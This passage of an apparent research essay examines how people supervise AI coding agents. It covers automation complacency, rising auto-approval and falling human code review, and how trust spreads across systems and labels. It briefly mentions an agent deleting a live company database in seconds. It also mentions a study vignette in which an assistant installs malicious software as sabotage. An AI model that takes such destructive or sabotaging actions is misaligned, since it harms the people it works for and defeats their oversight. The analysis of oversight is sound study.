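The formula fails when damage is immediate and permanent, because checking afterwards can't undo it. The choice is then whether to check each action in advance. If an action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a $20 check catches 90% of errors, the check is worth making when an error would cost more than about $2,200. Most small code edits would fall below that threshold, and almost any deletion from a company's live database would exceed it.

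Moray's objection weakens some of the laboratory evidence. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, as the complacency account predicts. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The best strategy in the model was also the same at every level of reliability, unlike in the simple case above, so whether more reliable machines need less checking depends on the task.

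Nobody in the Skitka experiment specified how bad it was to miss an event, so the students' best rate of checking is unknown. Students with the aid steered no better in the joystick task than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult. This suggests that they weren't checking less to save attention for steering. They seem to have gained nothing measurable from checking less, except perhaps better responses to the events that the aid announced.

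### Approving less and interrupting more

There are now large records of how people use coding agents outside the laboratory. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval instead of the default step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

This looks like the drift that the cockpit research would predict, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes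 the same increase as slight.

The interruption rate can't settle this because it doesn't measure how many mistakes needed an interruption. Suppose new users face 10 mistakes in every 100 turns and interrupt to stop 5 of them, while experienced users face 30 and stop 9. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they stop only 30% of the mistakes, compared with 50% for new users. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. New users can also refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, so some of the extra interruptions by experienced users may replace refusals.

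Many interruptions happen for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic did not break these reasons down by how experienced the users were.

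The comparison between new and experienced users also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that heavily may have been more willing to hand over control from the start. If so, their higher rate of automatic approval is partly due to that willingness rather than to experience.

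Monitoring an agent's work can be a better use of attention than approving each action. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, while someone watching the overall direction of the work could notice a mistake that no single step reveals. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Among its own employees, the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This offers some support for Anthropic's argument, because people should intervene less when an agent needs less help.

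The agent can also help decide when a person should look. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises a problem, but not when it makes a mistake confidently. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Monitoring works better when damage happens slowly and can be reversed. A developer who watches an agent edit files can stop it halfway and restore the old version. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and someone watching the screen would probably have read about it only after it was over. Switching from approving such actions to monitoring them removes the checkpoint, however attentive the user is.

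Attention also fades, and Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for people. Most agent turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who is supposed to monitor an agent for 45 minutes will usually do something else as well, and people in the 1993 experiments missed failures when their attention was divided.

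Among Anthropic's business customers, about 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The drop is partly unavoidable, because approving each of thousands of steps is impractical. But longer and harder tasks also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

This evidence leans heavily towards programming, which made up nearly half of the customers' agent activity and almost all use of Claude Code. Anthropic says software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare it before release. A lawyer checking an agent's reading of 300 contracts may have to read the contracts. People who learned to monitor agents while programming may bring the same habits to such work, where those habits might be inadequate. Another Anthropic study, on expertise and Claude Code, found that over seven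 months the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, and that people used the agent more for running and deploying code, analysing data and writing documents.

### When there is too much to review

A company may also check less because it has no time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that output per engineer, measured in merged pull requests, should double within a year with the help of AI. By April 2026 developers were producing 44.3 pull requests a month each, up from 21.2. The paper's main estimate is that developers' own use of AI increased output about 1.5 times, but it can't establish how much of the rest of the increase was also due to AI.

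The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages don't show the full change, because the total grew so much. For every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 3,100 in the later one. On that scale, the number with written human comments rose from about 390 to 650, so people were doing more reviewing than before. But the number without any human review rose ninefold, from roughly 110 to 990.

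Some of this has causes other than complacency. The reviewers' workload doubled, and late in the study the company began, as a matter of policy, to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly exclude from automation bias any errors by people whose workload made proper checking unreasonable. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment. This suggests complacency more strongly, although someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

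There is also little sign that reviewers checked AI's work less carefully than other work. The company attached a "created-by-ai" tag to pull requests it attributed to AI. After the mandate, tagged changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. If the tag had made reviewers trust the code more, we would expect fewer reviews and comments. He and colleagues treat this comparison as correlational, since they don't know how the company applied the tag, and by the end about 90% of pull requests carried it.

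He and colleagues read two results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

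The flat rate has several possible explanations. The AI's code may have improved, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or human review may never have caught many serious faults at this company. More faults may also have got through unnoticed, which wouldn't raise the rate because developers reverse a change only after somebody finds something wrong with it. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests as a whole grew to 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no records linking fixes to faults, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new.

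A company can test how well its reviewers are still checking by planting a few known faults in changes awaiting review and counting how many they catch before release. Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers are catching a smaller share of the faults, which the company can't learn from the number of changes merged or reversed.

### An old record and a weaker checkpoint

Complacency happens within one system. For example, a developer who stops reading Claude Code's changes because the last 200 were good is still trusting the same product with the same task. None of the experiments above tested whether people who grow careless with one machine also check a different one less, so they don't show whether a shared label carries trust from one use of AI to another.

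Lapses in checking affect the record that a label might carry. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its changes, and reviewers catch 90% of them for ten months. In the next two months, hurried or inattentive reviewers catch only 60%. The rate of uncaught errors rises from 1% to 4% of changes, but with a steady volume of work, the average for the year is 1.5%. A manager who cites that average when proposing an agent for another department will describe it as the result of careful human review. By then, the rate of uncaught errors is more than twice the average, even in the agent's original job.

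## Does trust in one automated system spread to others?

A developer who stops reading an agent's changes is judging an agent they have used. If a label carries trust, people must also use experience from elsewhere to form expectations of products they have never used, or of jobs they have never seen an agent do. Researchers call this trust transfer, a change in trust in one system or task caused by experience with another.

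Experiments have found that trust transfers between instruments on a panel, between unrelated AI systems and between the tasks of a single AI system. In most of these experiments, researchers made something fail and measured how far the distrust spread. The argument about labels concerns the opposite case, in which success at one job makes people too confident about another. There is much less evidence about this case.

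### Instruments on one panel

Someone who supervises several automated devices can judge each one separately. If an altitude alarm goes off for no reason, they trust that alarm less and the other devices as much as before. Psychologists call this component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, the person judges all the devices as a whole, so a faulty alarm also makes them doubt the fuel gauge. In Lee and See's terms, system-wide trust lacks functional specificity.

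In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people carried out a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one overall judgment rather than judge each separately. Keller and Rice also published a journal article on the question, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in that work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

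A single overall trust figure is too low for the good aid and too high for the bad one, like the manager's 88% in the earlier example of code changes and database clean-ups. Research on system-wide trust has concentrated on how people come to doubt the good aid. For shared labels, the bigger problem is that people trust the bad aid too much because of the good one's record.

In those early experiments, the faulty aid made up half the system, so it was hard to ignore. Rice and colleagues describe a 2010 follow-up by Rice and Geels with four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. Participants had no second task to distract them, but the faulty aid still lowered their trust in the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70% reliable and seven that never failed, and distrust still spread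 to the perfect aids. Someone who averaged all eight would expect about 96% reliability from each, which is 4 points too low for the seven perfect aids and 26 points too high for the faulty one.

The faulty aid in the eight-gauge experiment either raised false alarms or missed real faults, and the false alarms spread more distrust. This may be because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. If so, an AI agent's unnoticed mistakes won't lower trust in that agent or in others.

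*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews earlier experiments, only some of which found system-wide trust. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could fall without changing trust in the other two. Later researchers tried to help people tell components apart, with little success. Feedback on each component stopped people from trusting them all equally, but distrust still spread. It also spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape.

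Lopez and colleagues point out that most of these experiments gave people about an hour or less with the system. Only three ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. This fits Lee and See's view that general expectations matter less as a person gains direct experience.

### Oxygen masks and airline bosses

Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, randomly assigned to some of them, the oxygen masks drop by mistake, and the pilot explains that the automation controlling the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. In the other version, nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen in the seat. Those who had imagined the failure trusted the devices less, although they knew nothing about how well the devices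 other than the masks worked. A second survey, of 120 people, used a rental car instead of a plane. People who imagined the low-fuel light coming on when the tank was almost full had less trust in devices such as the antilock brakes. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports another survey of airline passengers, in which trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the one that failed.

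For *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice (2016) recruited 392 people, half from India and half from the United States, and asked about the staff as well. Each person read either the oxygen mask story or a version without the failure. Those who read about the failure had less trust in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive. They also felt much worse. On a scale from −3 to +3, Americans' feelings averaged 1.2 for the uneventful flight and −1.3 for the flight with the failure, while Indian participants' averaged 1.0 and −0.5. Mehta and Rice conclude from a statistical analysis that emotion explained most of the loss of trust. But they measured feelings and trust in the same questionnaire, so losing trust may have made people feel worse.

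These passengers may have been partly right. The mechanics who failed to keep the masks working probably also service the landing gear, and the chief executive sets the maintenance budget. A failure is evidence about anything else that may share its cause. The gauge experiments are better evidence of mistaken distrust, because participants could watch the good aids working. Surveys about imaginary flights are also weak evidence of behaviour, since nobody had to decide whether to board.

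### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would separate the parts of a system better if each seemed to be a different character. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for every room, and the rest had an assistant with its own name and voice in each room. All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, the voice assistant failed 40% of the time in the living room but never in the other rooms.

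| Average trust (0–100) | One voice, before failures | One voice, after failures | Four voices, before failures | Four voices, after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

Among students who heard four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, with small, statistically insignificant drops elsewhere. Students who heard one voice also lost trust in the living room, but their trust in each of the other rooms rose by 18 to 23 points. The shared voice did link trust across the rooms, but in the opposite direction from the gauge experiments.

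Lopez and colleagues had not expected this. A room that always works may look more impressive beside one that often doesn't. The students may also have still been learning how reliable the rooms were. When they rated their trust at about 46, everything was working perfectly, but they had asked for help with each room only about four times. Learning alone doesn't explain why students with four voices, whose other rooms worked just as well, did not raise their ratings.

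The students with four voices had the more specific trust, since failures in one room did not change their opinion of the others. Their trust was also worse calibrated, at about 42 for lights that never failed. So keeping separate opinions of different systems does not guarantee that those opinions are accurate. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. If the same is true of AI agents, giving each one a distinct identity could change how much people say they trust it more than how much they delegate to it.

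### From one AI to all of them

The parts in these experiments belonged to a single plane, car or house. Two AI systems may share nothing but the label "AI", so distrust that spreads between them looks more like an effect of the category.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on AI in public services such as benefits allocation. They found that people generalized an algorithm's failure more broadly than a human's. In four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, AI errors damaged opinions of other AI systems more than comparable human errors damaged opinions of other people. This seems to be because people regard AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors.

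In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly were less willing to use other, unrelated ones, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026). The bad experience seems to have lowered their confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

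People can reasonably generalize more from a machine's error than from a person's. If one benefits clerk misreads a form, another clerk may well read it correctly, but software that misreads the form will do so in every office that uses it. The inference is much weaker when the offices use different software, and people often don't know which software an office uses.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) comes closest to testing a label, because its participants rated whole categories by name. In the first study, 720 people each read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants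 in general were to do so.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and the rating for human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so Manoli and colleagues did not find here, as Longoni and colleagues had, that people generalize more from AI than from humans.

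The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's misconduct still counted against AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not count against humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. Another possible explanation is that most adults have known hundreds of people but used only a few AI systems, so one bad colleague changes their view of humans less than one bad AI changes their view of AIs. If so, the double standard should weaken as people use more AI systems.

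These studies are good evidence that people hold opinions about a category and revise them after reading about one member, which supports the first premise of the argument about labels. But the opinions are about morality, and someone could think chatbots are unethical and still trust them to add up a column of figures. The studies also can't isolate the effect of the label, because people know much more about AI than its name. The next section covers experiments that change only the wording.

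### One assistant, several tasks

People can also carry trust from one task to another within the same product. A ChatGPT user may ask it to correct an essay and then, in the same window, to plan a holiday.

Biswas and colleagues recreated this situation with a simulated assistant. Their 240 participants, all US adults, did ten rounds each of three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when it looked for grammar errors, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right. In each round they could answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then they saw the correct answer and revised their estimate.

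Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their opening estimate for the next was about 3 points higher (4.3 points in a simpler statistical model).

Personality could explain part of this. People who said they generally trust automation gave higher opening estimates on every task, and they will tend to give high final estimates too, whatever they have just seen. The main model adjusts for lasting differences between participants, but perhaps not completely. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next opening estimate. This is stronger evidence, because the task order was random and so personality can't explain it. Actual accuracy had no further effect once the analysis included participants' own estimates, so people carried over their impression of the assistant's performance,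 which may differ from its actual performance.

#### How much should people carry over?

Some of this carryover can be rational. The same assistant did all three tasks, so its performance on one is some evidence about the others, as in the earlier discussion of partial pooling. Biswas and colleagues treat all of the carryover as irrational, but their standard, that a rational person would reset their trust completely before an unrelated task, is too strict.

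Suppose an assistant's accuracy on a task is the sum of a general level, the same for all its tasks, and an adjustment specific to the task. Let G be the variance of the general level from one assistant to another, and S the variance of the adjustments. In a simple version of this model, each extra point in a person's estimate for one task should add

G / (G + S)

points to their estimate for another. If general levels have a standard deviation of 10 points and adjustments one of 15, this is 100/325, or about 0.3, which is what the participants did. If adjustments have a standard deviation of 30 points, the right figure is 0.1, and the participants carried over three times too much. So nobody can say whether 3 points in 10 is excessive without knowing how closely an assistant's abilities at different tasks go together.

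In this experiment, the carryover misled people. Participants who had just done the picture questions, where the assistant was 90% accurate, moved on to a task where its accuracy averaged 45%, while those who had just done the grammar task moved on to one where it averaged 75%. High expectations therefore tended to precede poor performance. But the researchers had arranged this pattern, and participants had no way of knowing it.

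Under the formula, the right carryover between two products that have only the word "agent" in common is close to zero, because they share little general level. The shared label could do harm if people still carried over 3 points in 10, which would be a clear mistake. Biswas and colleagues used a single assistant throughout, so their experiment can't show whether people make this mistake.

#### From belief to reliance

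Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer when their estimates were higher. Together with the carryover, this result gives a rough idea of how much trust transfer affects behaviour. If two people finish one task with estimates of 85% and 35%, the first will start the next task with an estimate about 15 points higher than the second's. If the second person then has a 50% chance of letting the assistant answer, the first has a chance of about 56%.

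That effect is modest, and participants could correct it because they saw the right answer after every round. Even so, they revised their estimates only about half as fast as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) requires. An unchecked agent's mistakes may be discovered weeks later or never, so a mistaken initial estimate could last much longer than it did in this experiment.

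### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied smaller steps, from one question to another. They define the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. To measure this, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

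For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom should not change people's expectations about arithmetic, according to a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgments. Because changes were so rare, the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to produce them, so the full set of judgments overstates how often people generalize.

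This is compatible with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found. One answer about a sitcom is very weak evidence about anything else, so people were right to ignore it. People learn much more from ten rounds of a task. Those in the survey also knew nothing about the model, not even its name, so they had no brand or earlier experience to connect the two questions.

When people did generalize, they usually had a sensible reason, but the models didn't always perform as expected. In one example, Meta's Llama 2 model correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle about the same three players. A person who could solve one of these puzzles could almost certainly solve the other, but Llama 2 failed the second one.

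A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but users who see it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics and so get more wrong answers than users who give the first model only arithmetic.

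The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models of the time. They scored each model on how well its performance matched people's estimated beliefs, and varied how much a wrong answer counted. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). For a user who wanted to be 99% sure, it had the worst (0.379), slightly below the much weaker Alpaca (0.392).

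The gap at the 99% level is very small, though. The score there almost entirely measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. A score of about 0.38 or 0.39 means that people gave these answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whether they came from GPT-4 or Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues also used a sample of 500 question pairs and a statistical model's predictions of what people would believe. So the evidence that GPT-4 made people more overconfident than weaker models did is weak. The scores do show that people were overconfident about all eight models, and that GPT-4's greater ability did not help them see where it would fail. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may fail in different places.

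An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) offers an explanation for such mistakes. In the laboratory experiments it describes, people assumed that tasks difficult for humans are also difficult for AI, so they read too much into an AI's successes on tasks people find hard and its failures on tasks people find easy.

This is some of the best evidence that trust itself can spread too far. Most people would find it hard to write a working program overnight, while tidying old database records seems like a job for a careful trainee. Someone who has seen an agent write the program may feel sure it can be trusted with the records. The experiments didn't involve agents or databases, but they lead us to expect this inference from the hard job to the easy one.

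### Does distrust spread more easily than trust?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Mehta and Rice cite him for the stronger claim that people who lose trust may never regain it. If the principle holds for AI, good experiences with some agents might raise trust in others only a little, while a single disaster could damage the reputation of every product called an agent.

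Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found something similar in a betting game. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. For some participants, five of the early answers were wrong despite high confidence scores.

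In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen those five answers had largely relearned when to believe the AI, judging its answers almost as accurately as people who had not seen the five (90% against 92%). But they still acted on the AI's answers with less confidence, betting 5.3 cents on average against 6.8.

In another version, the questions were about either trivia or mathematics, and only one type included the confident mistakes. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so people distinguished between the two, but more than half of the effect spread to the type without the mistakes. The bets measure trust in the AI imperfectly, because someone certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that. Lower bets show that people felt less sure whether the AI was right or wrong.

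The judgments Vafa and colleagues collected show a similar imbalance. In their statistical model, people had a 46% chance of changing their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

However, people can react more strongly to failure than to success without being biased. Suppose someone expects an agent to succeed 80% of the time, and believes this about as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in eight of ten attempts. One more success would raise their estimate to nine in eleven, or 82%. One failure would lower it to eight in eleven, or 73%. The failure moves the estimate four times as far because it was less expected. If the person is right about the agent, successes are also four times as common, so trust does not drift downwards over time.

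The reverse is true for someone who expects success only 20% of the time. A success raises their estimate by 7 points, and a failure lowers it by 2. Only a third of developers in the Stack Overflow survey trusted the accuracy of AI tools, so an agent's success may change quite a few people's estimates more than its failure would. The asymmetry Slovic described would then depend partly on people's initial expectations.

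Some other results also fit poorly with a general rule that only distrust spreads. When all four rooms shared a voice, a failure in the living room made students trust the other three more. In the experiments on human difficulty, people read too much into impressive successes. Manoli and colleagues also review research on relations between groups of people, in which a friendly encounter with one member of another group often improves opinions of the whole group.

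But no one has fairly compared how far trust spreads after an AI agent succeeds with how far distrust spreads after one fails. A fair comparison would need a success and a failure that were equally surprising and equally important. The oxygen mask and sabotage studies compared something going wrong with an ordinary day. Nobody in those studies read about an AI that did unusually well, so we don't know how far the resulting trust would have spread.

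Who sees an agent's failures probably matters as much as how strongly people react to them. By the asymmetry principle, a reviewer should give heavy weight to the mistakes they reject, but a manager who hears only about the finished work never learns of those mistakes. The manager may therefore be more willing than the reviewer to let the agent handle the company's email, despite knowing less about the agent.

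### From checked to unchecked work

None of the experiments described here moves people from checked to unchecked use of an AI system under one label. The gauge experiments change which aid is reliable. Biswas and colleagues change the task and the assistant's accuracy, but participants get the correct answer after every round. In the studies of government algorithms and workplace assistants, participants read about a failure and give an opinion, but they never decide whether to let a system act alone.

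This leaves a gap at the most important step in the argument. People who carry trust from grammar to travel planning misjudge how similar the two tasks are, while people who carry it from reviewed to unreviewed work may judge the task well but forget that someone else had been removing the mistakes. Someone could be good at avoiding one of these errors and bad at avoiding the other. For example, the students who used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks trusted it less when it was about to send an email, so they took some account of the stakes, but they had not first spent weeks seeing only corrected work.

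An experiment could test whether people carry trust from an agent's reviewed work to its unreviewed work. Participants would watch an agent that makes errors in 10% of its work and a reviewer who catches nine in ten of those errors. They would therefore see a 1% error rate in the finished product. They would then estimate the agent's error rate without the reviewer and decide which jobs to give it. Participants who know how much the reviewer catches and correct fully for the missing review should say about 10%, while those who don't correct at all will say about 1%.

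To test the label's effect, the researchers could tell half the participants that an "AI agent" did both the reviewed and the unreviewed work, and give the other half a different name for each kind of work. The software would be the same for everyone. If estimates were equally low in both groups, people would be forgetting the reviewer whatever the system was called, and narrower labels would not help. If estimates were lower only in the group given a single name, the label would be responsible for the difference.

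## What does the name itself do to judgments of risk?

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers have to change only the name of a thing and keep the thing itself the same. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman did this with pictures of animals in *Categories and induction in young children* (1986). In one set, they showed four-year-olds a flamingo, which they called a bird, and a bat. They told the children that the bird gives its babies mashed-up food and the bat gives its babies milk. Then they showed them a blackbird that looked much more like the bat, and said it was a bird. When the researchers asked what it gives its babies, most children said mashed-up food. Across all the sets of pictures, about two thirds of the answers followed the name rather than the appearance.

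A shared name made little difference when the children were asked about something they could judge by looking, such as weight. Names therefore seem to matter most for properties that people can't see. One of these is an agent's error rate without review, which a buyer can't observe in a sales demonstration.

Adults also expect some properties, but not others, to be shared by a whole category. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked students to imagine exploring a little-known island. When told that one sample of a new element conducted electricity, the students expected nearly all samples to conduct it. But when told that one member of a tribe was obese, they expected well under half of the tribe to be obese. If people think of AI agents as more like an element than like a tribe, they will infer a lot from one good agent about the rest. Some people probably think this way, since several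 of the studies in the last section found that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

Even if all agents were identical, good results from checked work would not justify trusting them with unchecked work. Unlike the way a blackbird feeds its babies, the harm an agent does depends on whether someone reviews its work.

### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of words for AI. It reports two experiments on software that makes or supports decisions. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of any system, and rated what it brought to mind. On a scale from 1 to 5, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence and "sophisticated statistical model"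 scored 3.44. The choice of term explained 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 44% in perceived familiarity.

The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, and here the term used made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, every term's average was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence", while the best-rated task (predicting the weather) and the worst-rated (diagnosing mental illness) were about 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have hidden an effect, because every term then meant "not a human".

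In the second experiment, 622 people each read a short story in which a system or a human manager made a decision about an employee called Chris. In one story, the decision-maker assigned him a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Only the term for the decision-maker changed between versions of each story. Participants then rated how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well.

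| Average trust (1–7) | Evaluating Chris's work | Assigning Chris work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

When the task was evaluating work, changing "artificial intelligence" to "sophisticated statistical model" raised trust by 1.2 points, which is nearly one standard deviation and conventionally a large effect. A repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller difference, because these two terms had the lowest and highest trust of the six tested and each group had only about 40 people. Ratings of fairness also varied with the term, but scores on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just did not.

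Calling a system "artificial intelligence" made it seem more competent in the first experiment, but in the second, people trusted systems with that label least to evaluate work. Because a label can suggest ability and still reduce trust, researchers can't tell from how impressive "AI agent" sounds whether any effect it has on trust would be positive or negative.

The task also mattered more than the term. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, twice the largest gap between any two terms on the same task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most trust of the six terms for one task and the least for the other. These results suggest that a label doesn't carry a fixed amount of trust from task to task. But both stories described the system as deciding "autonomously without human intervention", so the experiment can't show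 whether people would notice a missing reviewer.

The stories came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, which found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they used the terms "computer program" and "robot", but people trusted the manager significantly more with the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm". The results of polls about "AI tools" and polls about "agents" may therefore differ partly because of the wording.

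#### Smaller changes of wording

Other experiments have found weaker effects. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two AI tutors or two drones. One description in each pair used human-like language, such as saying that the product "knows" or "decides" things, and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description.

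Results varied around that average. In the first survey by Inie and colleagues, describing a product as a thinker attracted more trust. Of the 111 people who preferred a recommender product called IntelliTrade, 71 had read the human-like version. Describing a product as acting and choosing, which is closest to what the word "agent" suggests, made little difference for a self-driving product called HaulIT, where the split was 94 to 81. They conclude that the kind of product, combined with the kind of language, matters more than human-like language in general.

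Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read a text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then three stories about driving assistance. The two groups felt about equally confident using the systems (3.42 and 3.50 out of 5) and blamed them about equally when things went badly. Only two of 13 outcomes differed significantly. People who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent. These two results are weak evidence, because with 13 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or more would be significant by chance about 14% of the time. Both words are also flattering, so the study can't show how a flattering label compares with a neutral one.

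None of these experiments measured reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) came closer. It tested 2,610 people with an AI system that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw no label, some saw a basic notice that it was an AI, and some saw one of two more explicit warnings. The basic notice had no measurable effect. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by up to 0.18. Even the larger effect is small. A random person who saw the warning would report less trust in the system's morals than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

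So a new name or a warning can change what people say about a system without much changing how they use it. A company that renames its unreviewed agents, or adds a warning, can't assume that its staff will start checking the agents' work.

### The case of "Autopilot"

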